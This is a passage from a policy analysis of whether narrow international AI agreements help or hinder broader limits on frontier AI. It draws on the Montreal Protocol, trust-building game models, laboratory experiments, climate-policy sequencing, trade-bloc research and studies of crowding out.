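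The small number of producers carries over to AI better than the other causes. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and they depend on a short supply chain for advanced chips, so negotiators can identify nearly everyone who must comply. But the number may not stay small. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States and China together led other countries by only a couple of years, and falling costs could let others in. A single new AI developer outside an agreement might lead its members to abandon it. CFC production could spread too, but a new factory added to the world total without putting established producers at a strategic disadvantage.

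No AI company would gain from wider rules in the way DuPont did, but some could gain in other ways. Developers behind the frontier might welcome a cap that held back the leaders, and companies that sell testing or security would gain customers. A leading developer could also gain if it wanted to slow down but feared that its rivals would not. Dugoua notes that the Montreal Protocol put competing companies on an equal footing. That benefit doesn't require a substitute product, but it disappears as soon as the developer suspects a rival of cheating, whereas DuPont could sell a new refrigerant whether or not it trusted its competitors.

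Trade restrictions could make up for some of this. Members of a chip agreement could refuse to supply countries outside it, much as the Protocol's members refused to trade CFCs with non-members. The threat would be strong against a country that imports all its advanced chips and weaker against one that makes its own. China, whose participation matters most, makes its own, although they are less advanced, so its main incentive to join would have to be American restraint.

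### The pace of revision

The parties adopted the London revisions 33 months after they signed the Montreal Protocol. That is fast for a treaty, but AI changes a great deal in 33 months. One measure of that change is the time horizon, developed by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent has a predicted 50 percent chance of success. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the AI has a predicted 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The AI itself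 is often several times faster than the person.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the interval between Montreal and London would contain

33 / 3.6 ≈ 9 doublings, and 2⁹ = 512

or growth of roughly 500-fold. The best public models in the update reach about 27 hours. Five hundred times that is 13,500 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work.

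This calculation illustrates a mismatch of pace and is not a forecast. Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the result. At four months, the figure Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart, growth over 33 months would be about 300-fold. Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Performance on real work also lags behind performance on the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own research.

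Even if the true growth were a tenth as large, treaty reviews would have difficulty keeping up. At METR's rate, there would be about 13 doublings in the four years allowed between the Protocol's assessments, and a little over two in the eight months an adjustment takes to become binding. The ozone panels could work on that schedule because a tonne of a given CFC did the same damage at the end of a review as at the beginning. If an AI panel spent two years studying a model, developers would have replaced it long before the panel reported. AI might eventually help speed up the assessments, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

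The mismatch affects some agreements much more than others. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear launch doesn't go out of date when models improve, because it governs a decision. A cap on training computation becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms allow developers to train more capable models with the same computation. The agreements that most resemble a frontier limit would therefore need revising most often.

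## How can a small agreement make a larger one easier?

The Montreal Protocol created much of the industry interest that drove its growth. Researchers have studied three other ways a small agreement can lead to a larger one. Each party can learn whether the other keeps its word. The agreement can leave behind institutions and trained inspectors that make the next step easier. Campaigners can also hold a government to a promise it made in the agreement, even if the government never meant to keep it.

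### Learning whether a rival keeps its word

The economist Joel Watson modeled a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each then repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or betray. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) studied an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the partners begin with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that the most efficient equilibria generally have the same pattern. Two trustworthy partners can reach cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are at first.

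A numerical example shows when this works. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its rival is trustworthy. If both comply with an agreement of size s, the government gains s. If it complies and the rival cheats, it loses 2s. Signing a full agreement (s = 1) at once is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

so the government should refuse, even though the rival is probably honest. It would need a probability above two-thirds to sign.

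Now suppose the two sides start with an agreement of size 0.1 and go on to the full one only if the rival complied. A trustworthy rival complies both times, which is worth 1.1 to the government. If an untrustworthy rival cheats at once, the government loses 0.2 and stops there. The plan is worth

0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.66 − 0.08 = 0.58

But an untrustworthy rival may prefer to wait. If it complies with the small agreement and cheats on the full one, the government gains 0.1 and then loses 2, and the plan is worth

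0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × (0.1 − 2) = 0.66 + 0.04 − 0.8 = −0.10

In that case the rival's compliance is not evidence that it is trustworthy, because trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals both comply with the small agreement. A government that understood this would still put the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.6. It would keep its gain of 0.1 and go no further, and the small agreement would be inert. If more than a quarter of untrustworthy rivals would cheat on the small agreement, compliance would raise the probability above two-thirds, and the full agreement would be worth signing.

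A first agreement builds justified trust only if an untrustworthy party would lose something by complying, and that loss must be large compared with what the party hopes to gain later. Suppose a cheater gains 2s by cheating a partner who complies, where s is the size of the agreement. If the first agreement has size 0.1 and the second has size 1, the cheater can take 0.2 now or wait and take 2. It will wait unless it loses more than 1.8 by complying with the first agreement. Raising the stakes in modest steps makes waiting less profitable. If the second agreement were only twice the size of the first, waiting would bring 0.4, and any loss above 0.2 would lead the cheater to expose itself by cheating on the first agreement.

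Keeping a pledge about nuclear launch is weak evidence of good faith because a government that plans to cheat on frontier limits gives up almost nothing by keeping it. A duty to declare every large data center and admit inspectors is more revealing because it would seriously hinder a government planning a secret training run but only inconvenience one with nothing to hide.

The example also assumes that the government notices cheating. If untrustworthy rivals cheat immediately but inspectors catch only half of them, the rest go on to cheat on the full agreement, and the plan's value falls from 0.58 to 0.18.

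### Laboratory evidence

In *Building rational cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson tested the effect of growing stakes with 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 games, each against a new opponent. Each game had two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, a player could either take x points or give the opponent 3x. The values of x for the two rounds always added up to 10, and the experimenters varied the split.

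| Share of stakes in round two | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in round two | Average joint payoff (20 to 60 possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, but only about 5 percent more than with equal stakes. When the second round was worth nine times as much, most players cooperated in the first round and hardly anyone did in the second, much like the patient cheater in the example. Across all the games with money in both rounds, there were 232 pairs in which both players cooperated in round one. In round two, both players cooperated again in only 26 of those pairs, and both defected in 127.

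These games probably exaggerate how often trust collapses, since everyone knew the second round was the last. Governments seldom know they are dealing with each other for the last time. Still, the results suggest that early cooperation on something minor does not reliably predict what will happen when much more is at stake.

Starting small worked better in an experiment where nobody could profit from cheating. At Renmin University of China in Beijing in 2010, 256 people, mostly students, played in groups of four. In each period, every player chose whether to give a fixed number of points, the stake, to a common pool. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake. Players therefore had no reason to hold back unless they feared that someone else would.

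From the seventh period to the twelfth, all the groups faced the same high stake, 14 points in most sessions. They had reached it by different routes:

| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups | Succeeded in period 7 | Succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 points throughout, then a jump | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 18 | 12 | 11 |

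About 70 percent of the groups that started with low stakes were succeeding before the seventh period, whether or not their stakes had been rising. Many of the groups that had stayed at 2 points then failed when their stakes jumped. The share of their members who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a group failed if even one member did not contribute. The groups that jumped did not do significantly better than those that started high, although with 18 groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

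The experimenters then shuffled the players into new groups. At first, 86 percent of those who had played with rising stakes were willing to contribute, compared with 74 percent of the others, but their new partners often let them down and the difference disappeared by the next period. They had learned to trust particular people, and that trust did not carry over to strangers. Likewise, a successful AI agreement between two governments might be a poor guide to how a third would behave, or to how one of the two would behave under a new leader.

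### How far the experiments apply to states

Whether AI diplomacy resembles the Wisconsin game or the Beijing one depends on what governments want. If each would willingly slow down as long as the others did, they mainly need reassurance, which raising the stakes gradually can provide. If each would rather race ahead while its rivals stood still, a government may cooperate early only to exploit its rivals' trust later. Governments may not know which their rivals prefer, and officials within one government may disagree about their own preference.

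Countries have sometimes solved a problem like the Beijing one in steps. A ban on bribing foreign officials works poorly if some exporting countries stay out, because corrupt business can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Attempts to get other countries to adopt American-style rules all at once failed. Governments then reached the 1997 anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in smaller stages. This fits the laboratory result, but a single case cannot show that the stages caused the success.

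States also differ from the players in ways that make gradual trust harder to build. The experimenters chose the steps, while governments must negotiate each one and can stop at any point. Players learned the result of every round immediately, but a government might not discover a hidden data center for years. The sums were also small, with players in Beijing earning about $3 on average. On the other hand, the players could not talk, whereas governments can explain themselves and have intelligence services and long records of each other's conduct.

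The general pattern is more likely to carry over to states than the percentages are. Going straight from a nuclear pledge to frontier limits would be like the jump from 2 points to 14, and the experiments give little reason to think that success with the pledge would prepare states for it.

### Institutions that make the next step cheaper

Research on climate policy gives a more general account of how early measures help later ones. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) identifies four barriers to stricter rules: cost, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and fear that other places will not follow. An early policy helps if it lowers a barrier to the next one. One of the researchers wrote in Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) that future barriers should guide the choice of present policies. The sequence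 can make policy stricter, which Pahle and colleagues call ratcheting up, or widen its scope, which they call ratcheting out.

Institutions matter in this account because a regulator needs legal powers, trained staff and some public trust before it can enforce a demanding rule. California's 2002 law on emissions from new cars built on the state's experience with its Clean Air Act of 1988. A 2006 law then led to limits on the carbon content of fuels and a carbon market covering most of the economy. Pahle and colleagues say this is probably a case of widening scope.

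An agreement on AI chips would need inspectors who understand data centers and a procedure for settling disputes. A later cap on training could use both, along with the agreement's records. Much of the expense of the inspectors and the procedure comes at the beginning, so it would already have been paid.

But an early policy that removes one barrier allows rules to tighten only until another barrier stops them. A good inspectorate might change the minds of governments that reject frontier limits because they doubt that anyone could check compliance, but it will not persuade those that reject limits because they want the most capable AI for themselves.

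### Groups that gain from stricter rules

Environmental rules usually impose costs on a few well-organized companies and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else, so the companies have more reason to lobby than the public does. A government can change this by first creating an industry that benefits from the policy. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued for this order in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) and summarized it as "carrots buy sticks", a phrase quoted in CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis*. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) similarly recommends that the first climate measures focus on building support for later ones. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the approach with Germany and California.

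In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for many years. The guarantee attracted manufacturers and investors from outside the big utilities, which had resisted renewables. These newcomers became a strong lobby for the policy. Germany's renewables target rose from 20 percent of electricity by 2020 to at least 80 percent by 2050. In California, green businesses helped defend the state's climate law against a ballot initiative in 2010.

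An early measure can also become a burden, as the guarantee did. In 2013 the surcharge that German customers paid for renewables rose by almost half, and the government had to redesign the scheme. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power, from some or all of the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues warn of "bad" lock-in, in which the groups that a subsidy creates defend it and block the better policy that was supposed to follow.

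Governments often support renewables before they put a price on carbon. Of 54 governments that had adopted a carbon price before 2013, nearly two-thirds had first introduced one of two main kinds of support for renewables, according to findings by Meckling and his colleagues reported in Grist's *Want a global carbon price*. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found consistent sequences leading to carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters.

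However, the order of events is weak evidence of cause. Supporting renewables is politically easier than taxing carbon, so governments would tend to do it first even if it had no effect on what came later. The two-thirds figure would be more informative alongside the share of governments that supported renewables but never adopted a carbon price.

A recent American case counts against the theory. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered clean energy tax incentives worth up to an estimated $730 billion over ten years. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, partly because of the money flowing into their districts. Fourteen sitting Republicans had signed a letter asking the Speaker to keep the tax credits. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*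 notes that all 14 then voted for a budget package that would repeal them. By mid-2025 Republicans had "significantly undone" the law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's legislative legacy undercut by Trump repeal of IRA climate measures*.

The vote shows that party loyalty can outweigh local economic benefits, at least while an industry is young. Breakthrough Journal goes too far in treating it as a refutation of the theory, because the law was less than three years old, while Germany's renewable industry had more than a decade to organize.

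An AI agreement could also create groups with a stake in it, but they might support only some of the later steps. Suppose a narrow agreement requires outside testing of certain models, and a testing industry grows up around it. Those companies would gain if governments extended the tests to more models, but they would lose if governments stopped developers from building new ones, because there would be less to test. They might therefore help widen the agreement for years and then oppose a frontier limit.

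### Promises that campaigners can use

A government that signs an agreement without intending to change anything can still come under pressure to comply. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, call this the "paradox of empty promises". Human rights treaties are weakly enforced, so a repressive government can join one to improve its image. But campaigners can then point to that commitment when they demand better treatment of prisoners or dissidents. The paper cites Daniel Thomas's work on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which communist governments in Europe accepted human rights language they did not plan to honor. Activists then used the text to press for political change.

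Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked for the pattern more widely, in about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999. They graded each country every year on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, mainly using US State Department reports. They then compared the grades with how many of six core UN human rights treaties the country had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organizations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for income, democracy, population, trade and past repression.

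Countries that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to have worse human rights records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification sometimes made it harder for others to put pressure on a government. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But countries with more links to international organizations had better records.

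The finding that treaties do harm is the weaker of the two. It lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for differences between years, while the benefit of international links remained. They also could not tell whether ratification made repression worse or governments already becoming more repressive happened to ratify.

The evidence for leverage is also indirect. The main analysis estimated the effects of treaties and organizations separately, so it did not test whether campaigners achieved more in countries that had signed the treaties. People in freer countries may simply find it easier to join international groups. The Helsinki case is better evidence that a promise itself can be useful, because activists relied on a particular text.

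This kind of pressure requires people who are free to campaign and can find out what their government is doing. American groups could use an AI pledge in lawsuits, hearings and elections, but independent groups in China would have far less room to do so. Secrecy would be a problem in both countries. Families know when a relative has disappeared, but no outside group can see whether a human made the decision inside a classified military command system. A promise to publish a list of large data centers would be more useful to campaigners, who could check the list against satellite images and electricity records.

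## How can a small agreement prevent a larger one?

A government can point to a promise as proof that it has done enough, though campaigners can also hold it to that promise. The wording of a small agreement can hinder a larger one, and so can the way legislators, officials and rival states behave once the small agreement exists.

### Wording that shuts out other measures

An exclusivity clause declares that one measure will be the only one of its kind. A government that wants a stricter rule always needs enough support to pass it, but the clause also lets opponents say that the rule breaks a promise and gives other signatories a reason to object. CORSIA has such a clause, whereas Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol lets any country go further than the treaty requires.

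Preemption can also block stricter rules within a country, and it has more force than an exclusivity clause between governments because courts can strike those rules down. Often no court can enforce an exclusivity clause, so its effect depends on how much the governments mind being accused of bad faith.

### A coalition that splits

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a 100-member legislature. Thirty members want limits on frontier AI. Another 30 want only a narrow protection, such as a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, but would accept frontier limits to get it. The remaining 40 oppose frontier limits. A bill combining both measures passes with 60 votes. But if the narrow rule passes alone first, the second group already has what it wanted, and a later bill on frontier limits gets only 30 votes.

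Suppose each member who wants the narrow rule values it at 10 and values frontier limits at −4. A package of both is worth 6 to that member, who therefore prefers it to having neither. Once the narrow rule is law, adding frontier limits is worth −4, so the same member opposes them even though their preferences haven't changed.

The 30 supporters of frontier limits could try to keep the coalition together by refusing to vote for the narrow rule on its own. That fails if the 40 opponents vote for the narrow rule, which then passes by 70 to 30. The opponents have a good reason to do this, because the package then loses its majority. An AI company that fears frontier limits could gain in the same way by backing a narrow law it would otherwise have ignored. Governments make similar trades without voting. A state that would accept a cap on its training runs in return for a rival's nuclear pledge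 has less reason to accept the cap once it has the pledge.

But the coalition does not split if the first rule makes its supporters want broader limits. At least 21 of the 30 would have to come to support frontier limits. They might if inspectors found that developers were evading the narrow rule and that the rule could not work without control over training. *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) mentions a similar possibility in trade. A first tariff cut shrinks the domestic industry that competes with imports, which leaves fewer people to lobby against the next cut.

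Passing the narrow rule alone also does not hurt the supporters of frontier limits if the package would have failed anyway. If only 20 members had wanted the narrow protection, the package would have had 50 votes, one too few to pass.

### When small wins help

The political scientist Johannes Urpelainen has worked out conditions under which first steps lead to further ones. Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, assumes that governments cannot solve global warming under present political conditions. He proposes that they meanwhile build the technology and political support for more ambitious cooperation later, through a series of feasible "small wins" guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive climate regime. He applies the idea to technology agreements and to climate finance for developing countries.

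Urpelainen (2011), in *Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation*, had already used a formal model to explain why states might start small. If a state can lower its own cost of cooperating through domestic reform, the difficulty of enforcing an agreement gives it a reason to proceed gradually. Suppose meeting an ambitious climate target would cost a government 8, while cheating would cost it 6 because the other members would stop cooperating. The government would cheat, and the others, expecting that, would not sign. But the government would comply with a modest target that costs 2 to meet and 3 to break. If it then reforms its electricity market and lowers the cost of meeting the ambitious target to 5, it can credibly commit to that target too.

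The reform makes the difference here. A modest target that led to no reform would have left the cost at 8.

Urpelainen's advice is easier to follow when the people arranging the small wins share the larger goal. In the voting example, half of the coalition wants only the narrow rule, so those members have no reason to design it in a way that makes frontier limits easier to adopt.

### Negotiators' time and new institutions

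Talks on a small agreement take up officials' time and leaders' attention, but this blocks a larger agreement only if they would otherwise have spent that time and attention on the larger one. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, describe how a few countries hurriedly drafted an unambitious deal at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to avoid leaving without an agreement. The deal gave leaders something to announce, which may have eased the pressure on them. But they had not seriously discussed any draft before the conference, so it is doubtful that the deal displaced a binding treaty.

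Trade policy has a longer record. Preferential deals, in which countries lower tariffs only for chosen partners, multiplied after the Uruguay Round of world trade talks ended. The next round began in 2001 and was still unfinished when Limão surveyed the research in *Preferential Trade Agreements* (2016). Tariffs kept falling outside the world talks, as Richard Baldwin points out in an article that Limão quotes, so liberalization continued even though the preferential deals appear to have crowded out those talks.

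An agreement can also create an organization whose staff have budgets and expertise to protect. *International organization in time*, a book about reform in such bodies, argues that reforms bring increasing returns to the winners of past bargains, which makes an organization easy to divide further and hard to reunite. As governments train staff and write laws around an AI reporting scheme, it could become entrenched in the same way.

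A body that wants to protect the scheme it runs will probably welcome wider limits that it would administer and resist those that another body would. The Ozone Secretariat urged countries to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which expanded the treaty the Secretariat serves. ICAO objected to a European measure that would have operated outside its own scheme. An office set up to oversee a pledge on military AI might therefore support more military rules but see a separate agency for civilian training runs as a rival.

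### Activity that moves to what is not covered

When a rule covers only part of an activity, people can shift to the parts it doesn't cover. Trade economists have measured this with antidumping duties, extra tariffs that a government may impose on imports it considers unfairly cheap. In one study reported in Limão's survey, trade agreements with antidumping provisions reduced antidumping cases between members by 33 to 55 percent but increased cases against outsiders by 10 to 30 percent. Limão and Patricia Tovar found that when Turkey accepted limits on its tariffs in its customs union with the European Union, it became more likely to use other trade barriers. India cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. By the early 2000s it had offset much of the cut with antidumping duties and safeguards (temporary barriers against surges of imports), according to earlier work cited in Bown and Tovar's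 *Preferential Liberalization, Antidumping, and Safeguards* (2016).

A small agreement can shift activity to areas it doesn't cover. This reduces what the agreement achieves. It also makes a larger agreement harder if the uncovered activity grows and gains defenders, or if the official figures look so good that nobody sees a need for more. For example, if governments capped the computation used to train AI models but not the computation used to run them, developers could put more computation into running models, which can also improve results. Officials who counted only training would still report success.

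The shift can also be a reason to widen an agreement. When companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs and later HFCs, the parties to the Montreal Protocol extended the limits to both. Limão suggests that an agreement on tariffs alone would be worth little if governments could easily substitute other barriers, which may be why nearly all the trade agreements he examines also cover those barriers. Whether governments widen an agreement depends partly on whether they can see the shift. The ozone panels could follow the move to new refrigerants, but computation inside a company's data center is much easier to hide.

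### Holding back to bargain better later

If an agreement leaves the difficult limits to later talks, governments may spend the time in between strengthening their position. Beccherle and Tirole model this with two regions and two periods. In the first period each region sets its own policy, such as how much to invest in clean power. In the second they negotiate over emissions and payments to each other. If the talks fail, each pollutes as much as suits it. Leaving aside the first period, a region's payoff is

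payoff = breakdown payoff + α × joint gain from agreeing

where the breakdown payoff is what the region would get if the talks failed, and α is its bargaining power, a share between 0 and 1.

The formula gives each region a reason to make a breakdown in the talks worse for the other, which Beccherle and Tirole call the brinkmanship effect. In an invented example, two regions with equal bargaining power can each build coal plants before the talks. If the talks fail, a region's plants leave it 1 worse off and the other region 4 worse off. If the talks succeed, each region's plants reduce the joint total by 2, because some of them have to close.

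| Who builds | Breakdown payoffs (A, B) | Joint total if they agree | Final payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10, 10 | 30 | 15, 15 |
| Only A | 9, 6 | 28 | 15.5, 12.5 |
| Both | 5, 5 | 26 | 13, 13 |

Each region gains by building regardless of what the other does, so both build and end up with 13 instead of 15. The prospect of negotiating causes this loss. The plants lose money for their owner, so neither region would build if neither expected talks.

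The model also implies that a region with little bargaining power will prepare for talks to fail, because it can expect little more from them than it would get without an agreement. It would pollute more if they failed, so early investment in clean power is less useful to it. And if each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that has committed itself to polluting heavily gives the other more reason to cut its own pollution when talks fail.

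Together, these effects always make emissions after a delayed agreement higher than they would have been if the regions had agreed at once. In some cases, emissions are even higher than if the regions had never negotiated. But in one version of the model, where the regions are similar and damage is proportional to emissions, the regions make the same early effort whether or not they expect talks, and the later agreement then reduces emissions.

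Beccherle and Tirole apply the model to pollution permits. A government can sell companies permits today to pollute in future years. In the model, it would sell none if the regions agreed at once or never negotiated. If it expects talks later, it sells some, because the permits commit it to higher emissions and so improve its bargaining position. Beccherle and Tirole therefore advise governments that cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty to agree at least to limit such permits. A narrow agreement can thus reduce the harm from delay if it restricts what governments would use to improve their bargaining position.

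A government that expected talks on an AI training cap might stockpile chips or approve large data centers early to make its rival more worried about the talks failing. A temporary limit on stockpiles would serve the same purpose as the limit on permits. This brinkmanship effect is likely to weaken when there are many small participants, but talks between the United States and China would involve only two, both very large.

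The incentive arises only if governments expect serious talks, and it would be hard to detect because governments have many other reasons to want data centers. Governments also don't always hold back before negotiating. Before the Copenhagen climate talks, Europe committed to cutting emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level, or by 30 percent if there was a satisfactory agreement. Some observers thought this weakened its bargaining position, while others saw it as a way to show good faith and start real negotiations.

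### The test from trade policy

A country in a trade bloc charges its partners a preferential tariff and other members of the World Trade Organization a general one. The dispute over whether trade blocs are building blocks or stumbling blocks is about what happens to the general tariff on a product after the country gives its partners a lower one.

In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Limão (2006) used detailed US tariff data to compare products that came under a preferential deal after the Tokyo Round of world trade talks and before the Uruguay Round with products that did not. Countries may seek preferences for products on which they expect only small general cuts, which could distort the comparison. To allow for this, he predicted which products would get preferences from facts such as whether the partner already exported them. He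 found that without its preferential deals the United States would have cut its general tariffs by twice as much.

A trade preference is valuable only while other countries pay higher tariffs. If the United States gives a country duty-free access in return for help against drug trafficking, a cut in the general tariff makes that reward worth less. Economists call this preference erosion. Later research with the same method found that Japan's preferences kept its general tariffs 1.7 percentage points higher.

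Estevadeordal and colleagues found the opposite in Latin America, where they followed tariffs in ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001. In free trade areas, cutting the preferential tariff by one percentage point led to a cut of almost 0.2 points in the general tariff the following year. For an average industry, with a general tariff of about 15 percent, giving partners duty-free access lowered the general tariff by about 3 points. They found no such effect in customs unions, whose members are supposed to charge outsiders the same tariff.

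Their explanation is that preferences can be costly to the country that grants them. Buyers may switch from a cheap supplier outside the deal to a more expensive one inside it because the partner's goods are tariff-free. The government loses revenue and the country pays more for imports. Lowering the general tariff brings back some of the cheap supplier's business. The shrinking of protected industries was probably not the main cause, since it should have had the same effect in customs unions.

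Estevadeordal and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Limão's. First, Latin American tariffs were high, so switching suppliers was costly. Second, the United States and the European Union used preferences to obtain cooperation on matters other than trade, which gave them a reason to protect the value of those preferences. Limão's survey casts doubt on the second reason, because the blocking effect also appears in US and EU deals with developed countries.

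The initial tariff level explains more. Before the Uruguay Round, general tariffs averaged about 7 percent in the United States and Japan and 8 percent in the European Union, and preferences held back general cuts in all three. In Canada, where the average was about 12 percent, most preferences had no significant effect, and those under the North American Free Trade Agreement seem to have lowered general tariffs. Crivelli reanalyzed the Latin American data in 2014, allowing for changes that affected a whole industry in a given year. The average effect became insignificant, but a reduction remained for products whose general tariff had started above average.

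The Latin American result is also weaker for two of the region's largest economies. Bown and Tovar studied Argentina and Brazil over the same years and counted antidumping duties and safeguards as well as tariffs. The two countries' free trade area of 1990–1994 seemed to encourage wider liberalization when only tariffs were counted, but the effect disappeared when the other barriers were included. From 1995, as the countries formed a customs union, their trade preferences held wider liberalization back. Argentina opened 215 antidumping investigations between 1990 and 2001, 50 of them against Brazil. Its average general tariff fell only from 13.8 percent in 2002 to 13.1 percent in 2013.

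Trade deals remove restrictions and AI agreements add them, so the percentages have no direct counterpart in AI, but the incentives may apply to AI too. If countries that accept a narrow AI agreement get privileged access to advanced chips, they might oppose a general agreement that gave everyone the same access, because it is worth more while others lack it. If the narrow agreement instead put its members at a disadvantage against nonmembers, they would have a reason to press nonmembers to accept the same limits.

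## Does visible partial action reduce support for stronger rules?

Crowding out is a fall in support for, or effort on, a stronger measure caused by a weaker one. For example, voters may see that a government has done something about a problem and stop asking for more. Unlike most of the ways a small agreement can block a larger one, crowding out requires people to change their minds. Researchers have looked for it mainly in environmental policy, by reminding some people of a small step, not mentioning it to others, and asking both groups whether they support a tougher rule.

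### Voluntary action by companies

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies voluntarily limit the harm they do to the environment. Relatively modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, which gives companies a reason to adopt such programs. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

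The result for activists and officials is more worrying, since they should be harder to satisfy with a weak measure than the average voter. But lower support is not always a mistake, because a costly law has less left to achieve if a voluntary program has already removed half of the pollution. Crowding out does harm when people overestimate what the small step achieves or treat it as a reason to ignore the remaining problem.

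The finding on participation implies a trade-off for AI. A safety pledge signed by every leading developer is more useful than one with holdouts, but it is probably also more likely to persuade people that no law is needed.

### An easy measure next to a costly one

Another series of experiments tested whether a mild government policy reduces support for a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. Under this nudge, electricity suppliers would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

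The experimenters asked participants to imagine that they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, all participants decided whether to adopt each policy, and the experimenters varied the order of the two decisions.

| People compared | Small measure | Support for the tax when it was alone or came first | Support when the small measure was also available or came first |
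|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Green energy nudge, available | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Green energy nudge, available | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online, told more about the tax's costs | Green energy nudge, available | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online, told more about the tax's costs | Green energy nudge, available | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online, told more about the tax's costs | Retirement savings nudge, available | 44% | 44% |
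| 409 online | Green energy nudge, first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green energy nudge, first | 76% | 59% |

The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Support fell only when the small measure addressed the same problem as the tax. It fell even among the graduates who had worked on public policy, from 73 to 55 percent. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

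These percentages are probably less reliable than they look. With about 200 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only drops of around 14 percentage points or more, and the drops in the second and third rows were not statistically significant on their own. All the choices were hypothetical, and most participants were Americans paid 50 cents for a five-minute survey. However, the effect was consistently in the same direction and averaged 0.30 standard deviations across the environmental experiments, which is fairly small but clearly different from zero.

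The last experiment tested whether telling people how little the nudge would do could prevent the loss of support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who decided on it first and 60 percent among those who decided on the nudge first. A third group also saw the nudge first, but was told it would do little because most emissions come from other sources. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax, and support for the nudge hardly changed, at 79 percent compared with 82 percent without the explanation.

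A government could apparently admit how little a small measure achieves without losing support for it. But the evidence that such an explanation works as a remedy is weak. The 10-point drop it was meant to prevent narrowly missed statistical significance. The explanation might also have increased support for the tax among people who had never heard of the nudge, by reminding them how much pollution would remain, and the experiment had no group that could rule this out.

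### What people have already done themselves

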